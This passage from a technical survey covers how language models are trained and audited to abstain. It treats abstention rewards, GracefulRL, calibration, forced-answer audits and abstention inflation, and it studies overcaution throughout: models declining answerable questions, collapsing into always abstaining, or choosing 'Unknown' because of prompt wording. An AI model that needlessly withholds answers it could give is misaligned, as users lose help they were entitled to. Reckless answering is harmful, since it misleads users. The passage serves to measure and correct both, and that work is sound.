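Pan and colleagues object that a fixed abstention reward treats all questions as equally difficult. They propose estimating p for each question as the share of the group's attempts that were right, and setting the abstention reward to 1 − 2p. The reward for abstaining is then 1 on a question the model always gets wrong and −1 on one it always gets right.

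This changes how much better or worse abstaining is than answering, but it doesn't change the break-even point. Abstaining is still better when 1 − 2p > 2p − 1, which simplifies to p < 0.5.

| p | Expected reward for answering | Abstention's lead with r = 0 | Abstention's lead with r = 1 − 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The fixed abstention reward already accounts for difficulty, because the expected reward for answering depends on p. Pan and colleagues derive 1 − 2p as the loss that abstaining avoids minus the gain it gives up. This is the whole difference in expected reward between abstaining and answering, so using it as the abstention reward counts the difference twice. A developer who wants the doubled difference with another threshold t could use 4t − 1 − 2p, which equals 1 − 2p when t is 0.5.

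A wider gap can still speed up learning. But when the researchers put 1 − 2p directly into the reward, it raised the group's average reward on hard questions, which reduced the advantage of the rare right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Their final method, TIAR, calculates the advantages with the ordinary rewards of 1, 0 and −1, then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention. This doesn't move the threshold either, because the added term and the abstention's original advantage both change sign at p = 0.5.

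The estimate of p can be very rough. If seven of the eight responses abstain and the eighth is right, the estimate is 1 and every abstention loses a full point of advantage.

On AbstentionBench, TIAR had a higher F1 score than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 data sets. The F1 score is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions where it should and on few others. Winning on 17 of 31 is about what chance would give, and each result comes from a single training run.

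### Why a correct price can still train badly

The models that abstained on everything did so even though some answers were worth giving at the price set in training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this collapse in a maze task, where they could run many experiments with little compute. A small neural network has 50 steps to reach a goal, which earns 1. It can instead take a clear passage to a safe square, which earns t. Hitting a wall or running out of time earns 0. The goal is always reachable, so a network that learned the mazes well enough would not need the safe square.

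The network started with a success rate of about 20%. With t = 0.1, standard training taught it to ignore the safe square and accept many errors. With t = 0.2, it kept some successes but soon stopped improving. At every tested reward of 0.3 or more, it quickly learned to always go to the safe square. This was correct at first, since an attempt that succeeds 20% of the time is worth less than 0.3. But the network then stopped attempting the maze, so it never learned the skill that would have made attempts worthwhile.

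The mathematics explains why it doesn't recover. For a given task, let S, A and E be the probabilities of success, abstention and error, which add up to 1. Standard training maximises the expected reward, S + tA, by moving the model's parameters along the gradient, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. The gradient of S equals S × g(S), where g(S) is the average direction that makes successful attempts more likely, and the same holds for the other two outcomes. Because the three probabilities always add up to 1, the gradient of the expected reward can be written as

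(1 − t) × S × g(S) − t × E × g(E).

When the model abstains 99% of the time, S and E are at most 0.01, so both terms are small. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − A, provided the directions stay bounded. The gradient also shrinks when the model almost always makes errors. Rewarding the network for varied behaviour didn't prevent the collapse.

Their replacement, GracefulRL, maximises

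(1 − t) log S + t log(1 − E).

The first term rewards success and the second rewards avoiding errors, whether by succeeding or by abstaining. The logarithms make the objective respond to proportional changes. Suppose t is 0.4 and success rises from 0.1% to 0.2% while abstentions fall by the same amount. The expected reward rises by 0.0006, but the new objective rises by 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42. Near a policy of always abstaining, the gradient approaches (1 − t) × g(S), which doesn't vanish as long as some change in the parameters would make success more likely.

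The proof applies to exact gradients, but a training program estimates them from a limited number of attempts. If none of those attempts succeeds, the program has no success to reinforce. In the maze with t = 0.8, even GracefulRL collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update, though it kept some successes with 64. A developer who wants a very cautious model therefore has to run more attempts per update.

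### What the new objective does to the threshold

The logarithms also change which policy is best. Suppose an attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, and the model attempts it a share a of the time. Then S = ap and E = a(1 − p), so the objective is

(1 − t) log(ap) + t log(1 − a(1 − p)).

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

(1 − t)/a = t(1 − p)/(1 − a(1 − p)).

Multiplying out gives a = (1 − t)/(1 − p). When p is at least t, a is 1 or more, so the model should always attempt the question. When p is below t, the model should attempt the question only a fraction a of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it would never attempt it. The table shows the difference for t = 0.8.

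| p | Share attempted | Right | Wrong | Share attempted under Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 9% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 2% | 20% | 0% |

For every p below the threshold, the error rate is exactly 1 − t. Attempts below the threshold are useful during training, because the model can only get better at questions it tries, but after training each one has a lower expected score than abstaining at the stated price.

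Arora and colleagues tested GracefulRL with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model got 79.1% of the problems wrong at t = 0 and 8.9% wrong at t = 0.8, while its success rate fell by 3.1 points. Per 100 problems, that is about 70 fewer errors and 3 fewer right answers, which is a worthwhile trade if the penalty for an error is above about 0.04.

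At the cautious setting, t = 0.8, the model is still less accurate than its threshold requires. It can have been right on at most 20.9% of the problems at t = 0, so it was right on at most 17.8% at t = 0.8. At most two thirds of the answers it gave were therefore right, although each answer should have had at least an 80% chance of being right. At L = 4, which corresponds to t = 0.8, it would score about −18 points per hundred problems, while abstaining on everything would score zero. It does better than always abstaining only when L is below 2. The derivation predicts some of this shortfall, because the objective rewards occasional attempts at questions below the threshold.

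The researchers also tried standard training with the abstention reward set to a fraction of the model's current success rate. On mathematics, the smaller of two models had almost stopped abstaining by step 260. The larger one abstained on about 30% of problems for a while, then suddenly stopped near step 850.

In one experiment, rewarding caution led the model to win more games and hit fewer mines. In Minesweeper, a player must uncover every square that doesn't hide a mine. Arora and colleagues counted a game as an abstention if the model avoided the mines but didn't finish. With no credit for abstaining, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With t = 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The model trained without the credit made most of its errors late in the game, when a risky move could still win and a safe one would earn nothing. Standard training with t = 0.5 collapsed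 again, producing a model that never won and never hit a mine.

### Training on several prices at once

A model trained at one price suits one kind of user. An extension is to vary the price during training and state it in the prompt, so that the model learns to adjust. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the goal behavioural calibration, which means that the model answers when its chance of being right is at least t, for whatever threshold t the user states.

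They drew a random threshold t between 0 and 1 for each training question, put it in the prompt with the matching penalty, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics. The model learned to abstain, but the threshold in the prompt hardly affected how often it did so. Even at t = 0, where it should always have answered, it abstained so much that its accuracy was often lower than that of a model trained on correctness alone.

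Mohamadi and colleagues ran into the same problem. They trained a single model on five stated penalties from 0 to 10, and its abstention rate changed by only 8 points over that range, compared with 34 points between separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. The single model seems to have learned mostly one compromise penalty.

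Terven and colleagues tested this more directly with a control. They trained one version of Qwen3-14B with rewards that matched the threshold in the prompt, and another with the same prompts but rewards that always used a threshold of 0.75. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.2 in the second. The small response therefore came from the wording of the prompt, not from the matching rewards.

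GracefulRL is the exception. Its AIME results come from one model trained on five values of t, each expressed as a sentence about caution instead of a number. At t = 0 the sentence is "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure." At t = 0.8 it is "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." Changing the cue alone produced the large drop in AIME errors, so a single model can learn very different levels of caution. The cues also worked outside mathematics, with the F1 score on AbstentionBench rising from 0.47 with the cue for t = 0.2 to 0.68 with the cue for t = 0.8. Since the model saw only these five sentences in training, a developer who needs t = 0.9 would have to add a sixth and train again. Arora and colleagues changed both the objective and the form of the cue, so their results don't show which change made the difference.

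Wu and colleagues got better results by leaving the price out of the prompt. They trained the model to state its confidence with each answer, using the squared-error reward that averages over all thresholds, and applied the user's threshold afterwards. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, this model got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% after training on correctness alone. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.90, up from 0.79.

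The mathematics results didn't carry over to factual questions. On SimpleQA the model was right only 5.8% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 46 percentage points. With accuracy that low, almost all of the gap must be overconfidence. Wu and colleagues describe the result as on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a similar gap. Still, a user who set a threshold based on the mathematics results would receive many wrong facts.

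### Abstaining partway through the reasoning

A model that works through a problem in many steps can abstain before it finishes. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a right answer a reward of 1, an error 0 and an abstention t, and lets the model stop at any word. It applies Chow's rule repeatedly as evidence comes in, so the model stops as soon as the chance that its current line of reasoning will end in a right answer falls below t.

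One approach leaves the language model unchanged and estimates the chance that an answer is correct with a probe, a very small network that reads the model's internal activity. The probe learns from past reasoning that ended in right and wrong answers.

If the estimates are exact, the rule is never worse on average than always finishing or always abstaining, but it can still stop too soon. Suppose t is 0.5 and the current chance of success is 0.4, but the next step will reveal whether the approach works, moving the chance to 0.8 or 0 with equal probability. Stopping now earns 0.5. Taking one more step and then deciding earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Davidov and colleagues account for this value of waiting in their proofs and show that the rule is the best possible only when the underlying model already reasons as well as any model could.

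In experiments on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the rule let it answer only 10% of the time, 64% of its answers were right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. For Qwen2.5, the corresponding figures were 91% and 75%. Stopping early also saves computing, but the reward doesn't reflect this, since an abstention earns t however long the reasoning before it. A user who pays for waiting time would want the reward to fall as the reasoning gets longer.

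### A trained policy or an external threshold

The probe is an example of an external threshold, in which a separate step estimates p and the developer decides what to withhold. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with training the model to abstain by itself. They used Qwen3-14B and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, which are the scores from the error-penalty scale, each multiplied by 1 − t.

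They tested two external methods. The confidence filter prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true, then uses 500 questions with known answers to convert the model's score for "True" relative to "False" into a probability. The selector is a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 earlier answers to predict which are right. They convert its output into a probability in the same way. Scores in the table are points per hundred questions, averaged over the two thresholds.

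| Method | TriviaQA score | Answered | Answers wrong | NQ-Open score | Answered | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning versions | 0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Confidence filter | 2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Selector | 4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
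| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

Reinforcement learning did much better than the prompt, but on TriviaQA even the simple filter scored higher, and the selector did best. The selector's three training runs took under 2 hours in total, compared with nearly 24 hours for twelve runs of reinforcement learning. However, the selector needs an extra scoring step for every answer it checks.

On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than always abstaining. The researchers had calibrated the filter and the selector on TriviaQA, and the probabilities were too high for the new questions. The grader accepted only listed answers, which made the scores look somewhat worse than they were. After a partial human review, the selector's score was −0.40, which could not be distinguished from zero.

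Training the model itself worked better in two other studies. GracefulRL got more answers right at a lower error rate than a thresholded model trained to state its confidence, and Reinforced Hesitation scored higher than a similar baseline whenever errors carried a penalty. Part of the explanation is that the confidence estimates in these comparisons were sometimes poor. In the experiments by Arora and colleagues, the smaller baseline model gave only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and a threshold can't separate answers that share a value. The larger one lost accuracy late in training while its confidence estimates improved. The scale of training also differed, as Terven and colleagues trained each reinforcement-learning version on 504 questions, while Arora and colleagues drew on a collection of about 17,000 problems.

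The external threshold is the better choice when the price varies between users or is likely to change, because the developer can adjust the threshold quickly without retraining the model. It also suits developers who can't retrain the model or can afford only a short training run. Setting the threshold requires a few hundred questions from the product's intended users, with known answers, because the results on NQ-Open and SimpleQA show that probabilities can transfer badly from one set of questions to another.

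Training the model to abstain makes more sense when the price is known and stable, a program can check the answers, and there is enough compute for many attempts per question. It is also the natural choice when abstaining takes skill. A Minesweeper player, for example, has to choose safe moves throughout the game, and a filter that checks only the finished game can't change those moves.

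## Finding and correcting over-abstention

A model can still abstain at the wrong times after a developer sets a threshold, whether by training or with an external filter. OpenAI's web article *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a low error rate doesn't show that the abstentions prevented enough errors to justify the correct answers lost.

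### The loss on both sides

When a right answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention t, a wrong decision about whether to answer loses the difference between p and t:

- A needless abstention, where p is above t, loses p − t.
- A reckless answer, where p is below t, loses t − p.

At t = 0.75, withholding an answer with a 95% chance of being right loses 0.20, while giving an answer with a 30% chance loses 0.45. On the scale with an error penalty of L = 3, both losses are four times as large, so their ratio is the same.

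The size of the loss matters as much as the number of mistakes. At t = 0.75, withholding an answer with a 76% chance of being right loses only 0.01, so twenty such abstentions lose as much as withholding one answer with a 95% chance.

A needless abstention loses at most 1 − t, while a reckless answer loses at most t. At t = 0.9, withholding an answer that was certain to be right loses 0.1, and giving one that was certain to be wrong loses 0.9. At t = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 0.2. Over-abstention is therefore mainly a problem for users who can tolerate errors, such as people at a pub quiz.

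### The forced-answer audit

A developer can measure needless abstentions by auditing the model with forced answers, in four steps:

1. Run the test with the usual prompt and note which questions the model declines.
2. Run it again with an instruction to answer every question.
3. Grade the forced answers to the questions that the model declined in the first run.
4. Compare the share that are right with t.

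Kalai and colleagues give figures for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA in the methods section of their *Nature* article, which make a rough version of this audit possible. The table shows them as percentages, along with those for o4-mini.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |

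When told to guess, GPT-5 mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred. If its other answers stayed the same, 5.8 of the new answers were right and 55.9 were wrong, so a withheld answer had about a 9% chance of being right. On average, withholding these answers was better than guessing if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about a tenth of the credit for a right one.

GPT-5 mini has lower plain accuracy than o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%) because it abstains on some questions it could answer correctly. When told to guess, it got 21.8% right. Without that instruction, it gives 4.6 fewer right answers per hundred questions than o4-mini and 56 fewer wrong ones. At L = 1, GPT-5 mini scores −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2.

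The figures also put an upper limit on GPT-5 mini's loss from over-abstention. At t = 0.75, the loss is greatest if the 5.8 right answers it withheld each had a 100% chance of being right and the rest had no chance. That loss is 5.8 × 0.25, or about 1.5 points per hundred questions. If every withheld answer had the same 9% chance of being right, the loss would be zero.

GPT-5 mini loses far more points to reckless answers than to over-abstention. Only 43% of the answers it normally gives are right. At t = 0.75, its reckless answers lose between 11.6 and 15.6 points per hundred questions. The lower figure assumes that each answer has a 43% chance of being right. Although the model abstains on nearly two thirds of the questions, it still answers too often for that value of t.

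The average accuracy of forced answers doesn't show which withheld answers were likely to be right. Suppose a museum's chatbot declines 180 questions about obscure painters, where it has a 5% chance of being right, and 20 about the museum's own collection, where it has a 95% chance. It should have answered the 20 about the collection, but its forced answers would be right only 14% of the time overall, which makes the abstentions look sensible. A developer can find such cases by grading the forced answers separately for each topic. She can also force an answer to the same question many times and count how often it is right, since a single right answer may be a lucky guess.

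The instruction to answer may also make the model reason for longer, because it can't abstain, or skip the reasoning, because a guess is enough. To check, the developer can compare the two runs on the questions that the model answered both times. If those answers were right 43% of the time under the usual prompt and 35% under the forced one, the audit probably understates how often the model could have answered correctly when it abstained.

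### Measures based on answerable and unanswerable questions

Many studies label each question as answerable or unanswerable and, without forcing the model to answer, check whether it abstained on the unanswerable ones. *AbstentionBench* does this with 20 data sets, which include more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and others leave out a necessary detail. In one, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

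The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Their main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 70 or 405 billion parameters were barely better at abstaining than one with 8 billion.

Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The researchers suspect that rewards for correctness had trained the models to sound definite.

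Recall alone can't reveal over-abstention, because a model that always abstains has perfect recall. So the researchers also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were on questions where it should abstain. Precision was generally high, and they concentrated on recall.

High precision on such a test doesn't show that a model rarely over-abstains in use. Suppose a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, 89% of its abstentions are correct. If only 1 in 20 of users' questions is unanswerable, the figure falls to 30%, even though the model abstains on each type at the same rate.

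The false abstention rate, the share of answerable questions that a model declines, doesn't depend on this mix. But a question can be answerable without the model knowing the answer. Every SimpleQA question is supposed to have an answer, so all of GPT-5 mini's abstentions would count as false, even though about nine in ten of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. For answerable questions, the developer still has to make the model answer and compare the result with t.

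### When an extra option triggers abstention

A model may also abstain because of how a question is presented. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* calls this abstention inflation. The current version of the paper tests three models from 2026 on 1,000 logic problems, half from FLD, which is computer-generated, and half from FOLIO, which was written by people. In each problem, the model has to say whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every conclusion in the sample was either true or false. The table gives percentages.

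| Model | Problems | Right without "Unknown" | Right with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |

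Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. When the researchers added "Unknown" to ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

The researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", but this changed the share of problems on which the models chose the extra option only slightly, by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for its uncertainty.

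When forced to choose between true and false on the problems where they had abstained, the models got 66.1% right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. To correct for lucky guesses, suppose a model can solve a share k of these problems and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, which equals 0.661 when k is about 0.32. By this estimate, the models could have solved about a third of the problems they abstained on.

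The researchers call this share a strict lower bound, but the bound assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model with a 66% chance of being right on every problem would have the same accuracy without knowing any answer for certain.

The average also combines very different results. In five of the table's six rows, the model's forced answers to problems it had abstained on were right between about 60% and 83% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, the figure was only 52.5%, which is not significantly better than chance. Most of its abstentions there seem to reflect real uncertainty, although the paper presents this as the clearest case against real uncertainty because the model chose "Unknown" more often than it had previously been right.

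Whether the models abstained too often also depends on t, the accuracy above which answering scores better than abstaining. The study doesn't set t. Withholding answers that are right 66% of the time loses an average of 0.16 per problem at t = 0.5 and gains 0.09 at t = 0.75.

When asked why they had abstained, the models answered in at least 94.6% of cases that the problem had no definite answer. The paper also claims that their reasoning still contained the right answer. A program classified the reasoning behind the abstentions as supporting the right answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%. This difference could be due to chance, as noted in the appendix, so the claim depends on the forced answers.

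Even forced accuracy may overstate how many problems a model could have solved when it abstained. In logic, "Unknown" can be a correct answer, meaning that the premises don't settle the matter. Both data sets include such problems, and the models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of them. Without that option, the conclusion must be either true or false, so a model that can't find a proof may answer "false" by elimination. It had no reason to do so while "Unknown" was available.

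### What researchers found inside the models

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that affect whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with no known answer, questions with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and questions missing a document needed to work out the answer.

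Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word or part of a word a score. The researchers took the highest score for a word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score for one that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". The sign of the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer (positive) or abstain (negative) in 97.6% of cases.

The researchers then put an adjustable gate on each of the model's components, the small units that process text in each layer. They trained the gates to raise the difference on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a second pressure pushed all the gates open or all of them shut. Most gates followed this pressure. The components whose gates did not follow it make up what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit. In the median model, this circuit contained 5.2% of the components.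 Its components that favour answering were mostly in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome.

Next, the researchers amplified each group of components up to threefold. They also trained a small separate network to determine from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer.

| Change | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
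|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify the components that favour answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify the components that favour abstaining | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Let the separate network decide | 12.7% | about 24.5% |

The last figure in the table is calculated from the network's overall accuracy of 81.4%, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

Amplifying either group reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other. The share of correct decisions stayed at about 69% in both cases, so amplification changed how often the models answered without making them better at telling the questions apart. The separate network reduced both kinds of mistake. It raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points, and by 6.9 points on two data sets it was not trained on.

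As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, the study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. It counted declining an answerable question as a mistake even when the model would have answered it wrongly. The network therefore learned to recognise questions that have an answer rather than questions that the model would get right.

### How one model can err both ways

Without any changes, the ten models declined about a third of the answerable questions and answered almost as large a share of the unanswerable ones. So the findings that models answer too often and that they abstain too often can both be true. The question about the dog's medicine looks like an ordinary request for a dose, and nothing in it suggests abstaining, while the logic problems offered abstention as an option. If a model reacts to such features more than to its chance of being right, it will answer some questions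 recklessly and decline others needlessly.

These mistakes can cancel out in the overall abstention rate. Suppose t = 0.75 and a model faces 200 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 100 of them but declines 40 of those. It has a 30% chance on the other 100 but answers 40 of those. It abstains 100 times, as often as it should, yet it loses 40 × 0.20 = 8 points through needless abstentions and 40 × 0.45 = 18 points through answers it should have withheld. If the developer makes the model more cautious on all questions, the second loss shrinks and the first grows.

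### Matching the remedy to the cause

**Wrong threshold.** If nearly all the loss comes from one kind of error, the model may be separating good answers from bad ones well but using the wrong threshold. On a SimpleQA quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5 mini's usual behaviour would lose 5.8 right answers per hundred questions. Telling it to guess recovers almost all of them. Models often respond weakly to stated penalties between the extremes, so an external threshold is more dependable there. A developer who has trained the threshold into the model may have to retrain it with a lower penalty, especially if training has made it abstain on everything.

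If the withheld answers are right about as often as the ones the model gives, the model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right, and moving the threshold won't help much. The developer needs a better estimate of p, which she could get by training a selector, as Terven and colleagues did, or a probe of the model's internal activity. In either case, the training labels should record whether the model's own forced answers were right, not just whether each question has an answer. GPT-5 mini mostly doesn't have this problem, since 43% of the answers it gave were right, compared with about 9% of those it withheld.

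Over-abstention may be a prompt effect. To check, the developer can keep the price of abstaining the same, change details of the prompt that shouldn't matter, and see whether the abstention rate changes. If it does, and the forced answers are good enough to give, she can remove the option or instruction responsible. She can then ask for an answer first and decide separately whether to show it.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested two ways to prevent wrong answers from three older OpenAI models, using 50 questions, 10 of them answerable from the text supplied. The first was an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient. It eliminated wrong answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but each also declined 1 of the 10 answerable questions. The second was an external filter that checked whether repeated replies agreed, whether they stayed the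 same when the question was reworded, and how much they overlapped with the text. The filter withheld none of the answerable questions. But when two sources contradicted each other, it let through 70% of the replies from these two models, because the models consistently repeated what one source said. Using both methods caught those errors but did not prevent the needless abstentions. With only 10 questions of each kind, one abstention may be chance.

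Prompting a model to abstain doesn't always do such damage. On *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt describing when not to answer raised recall with little loss of precision.

In the study of abstention inflation, instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of good replies) made the two smallest Gemma 4 models more accurate but also more likely to choose "Unknown" on problems with a definite answer. On FLD, these abstentions rose by roughly one point for each point of accuracy gained. The two largest models showed almost no extra abstentions. The researchers suggest that training examples use the same words for questions that have no answer and questions that are too hard for the model, so a model can learn that "Unknown" is usually acceptable whenever a problem looks difficult.

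The developer can correct this by changing the training examples, and a small share of them may be enough. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 2.5% of the examples using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a behaviour. Replacing the responses in those examples with abstentions made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, and replacing them with answers made the models abstain less often. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had smaller effects. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had no consistent effect.

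This shows that a few examples can shift the abstention rate, but not that they teach judgement. Luo and colleagues replaced responses with stock abstentions whether or not the model could have answered, and they mainly measured recall on unanswerable questions. A developer correcting over-abstention should choose the new responses from a forced-answer audit of the training questions. The example should contain the answer where the model's forced answers are right more often than t, "I don't know" where they are right less often, and a statement of the fault where the question is faulty. The developer should then repeat the audit on new answerable questions, because recall on unanswerable questions does not measure whether the model is over-abstaining again.
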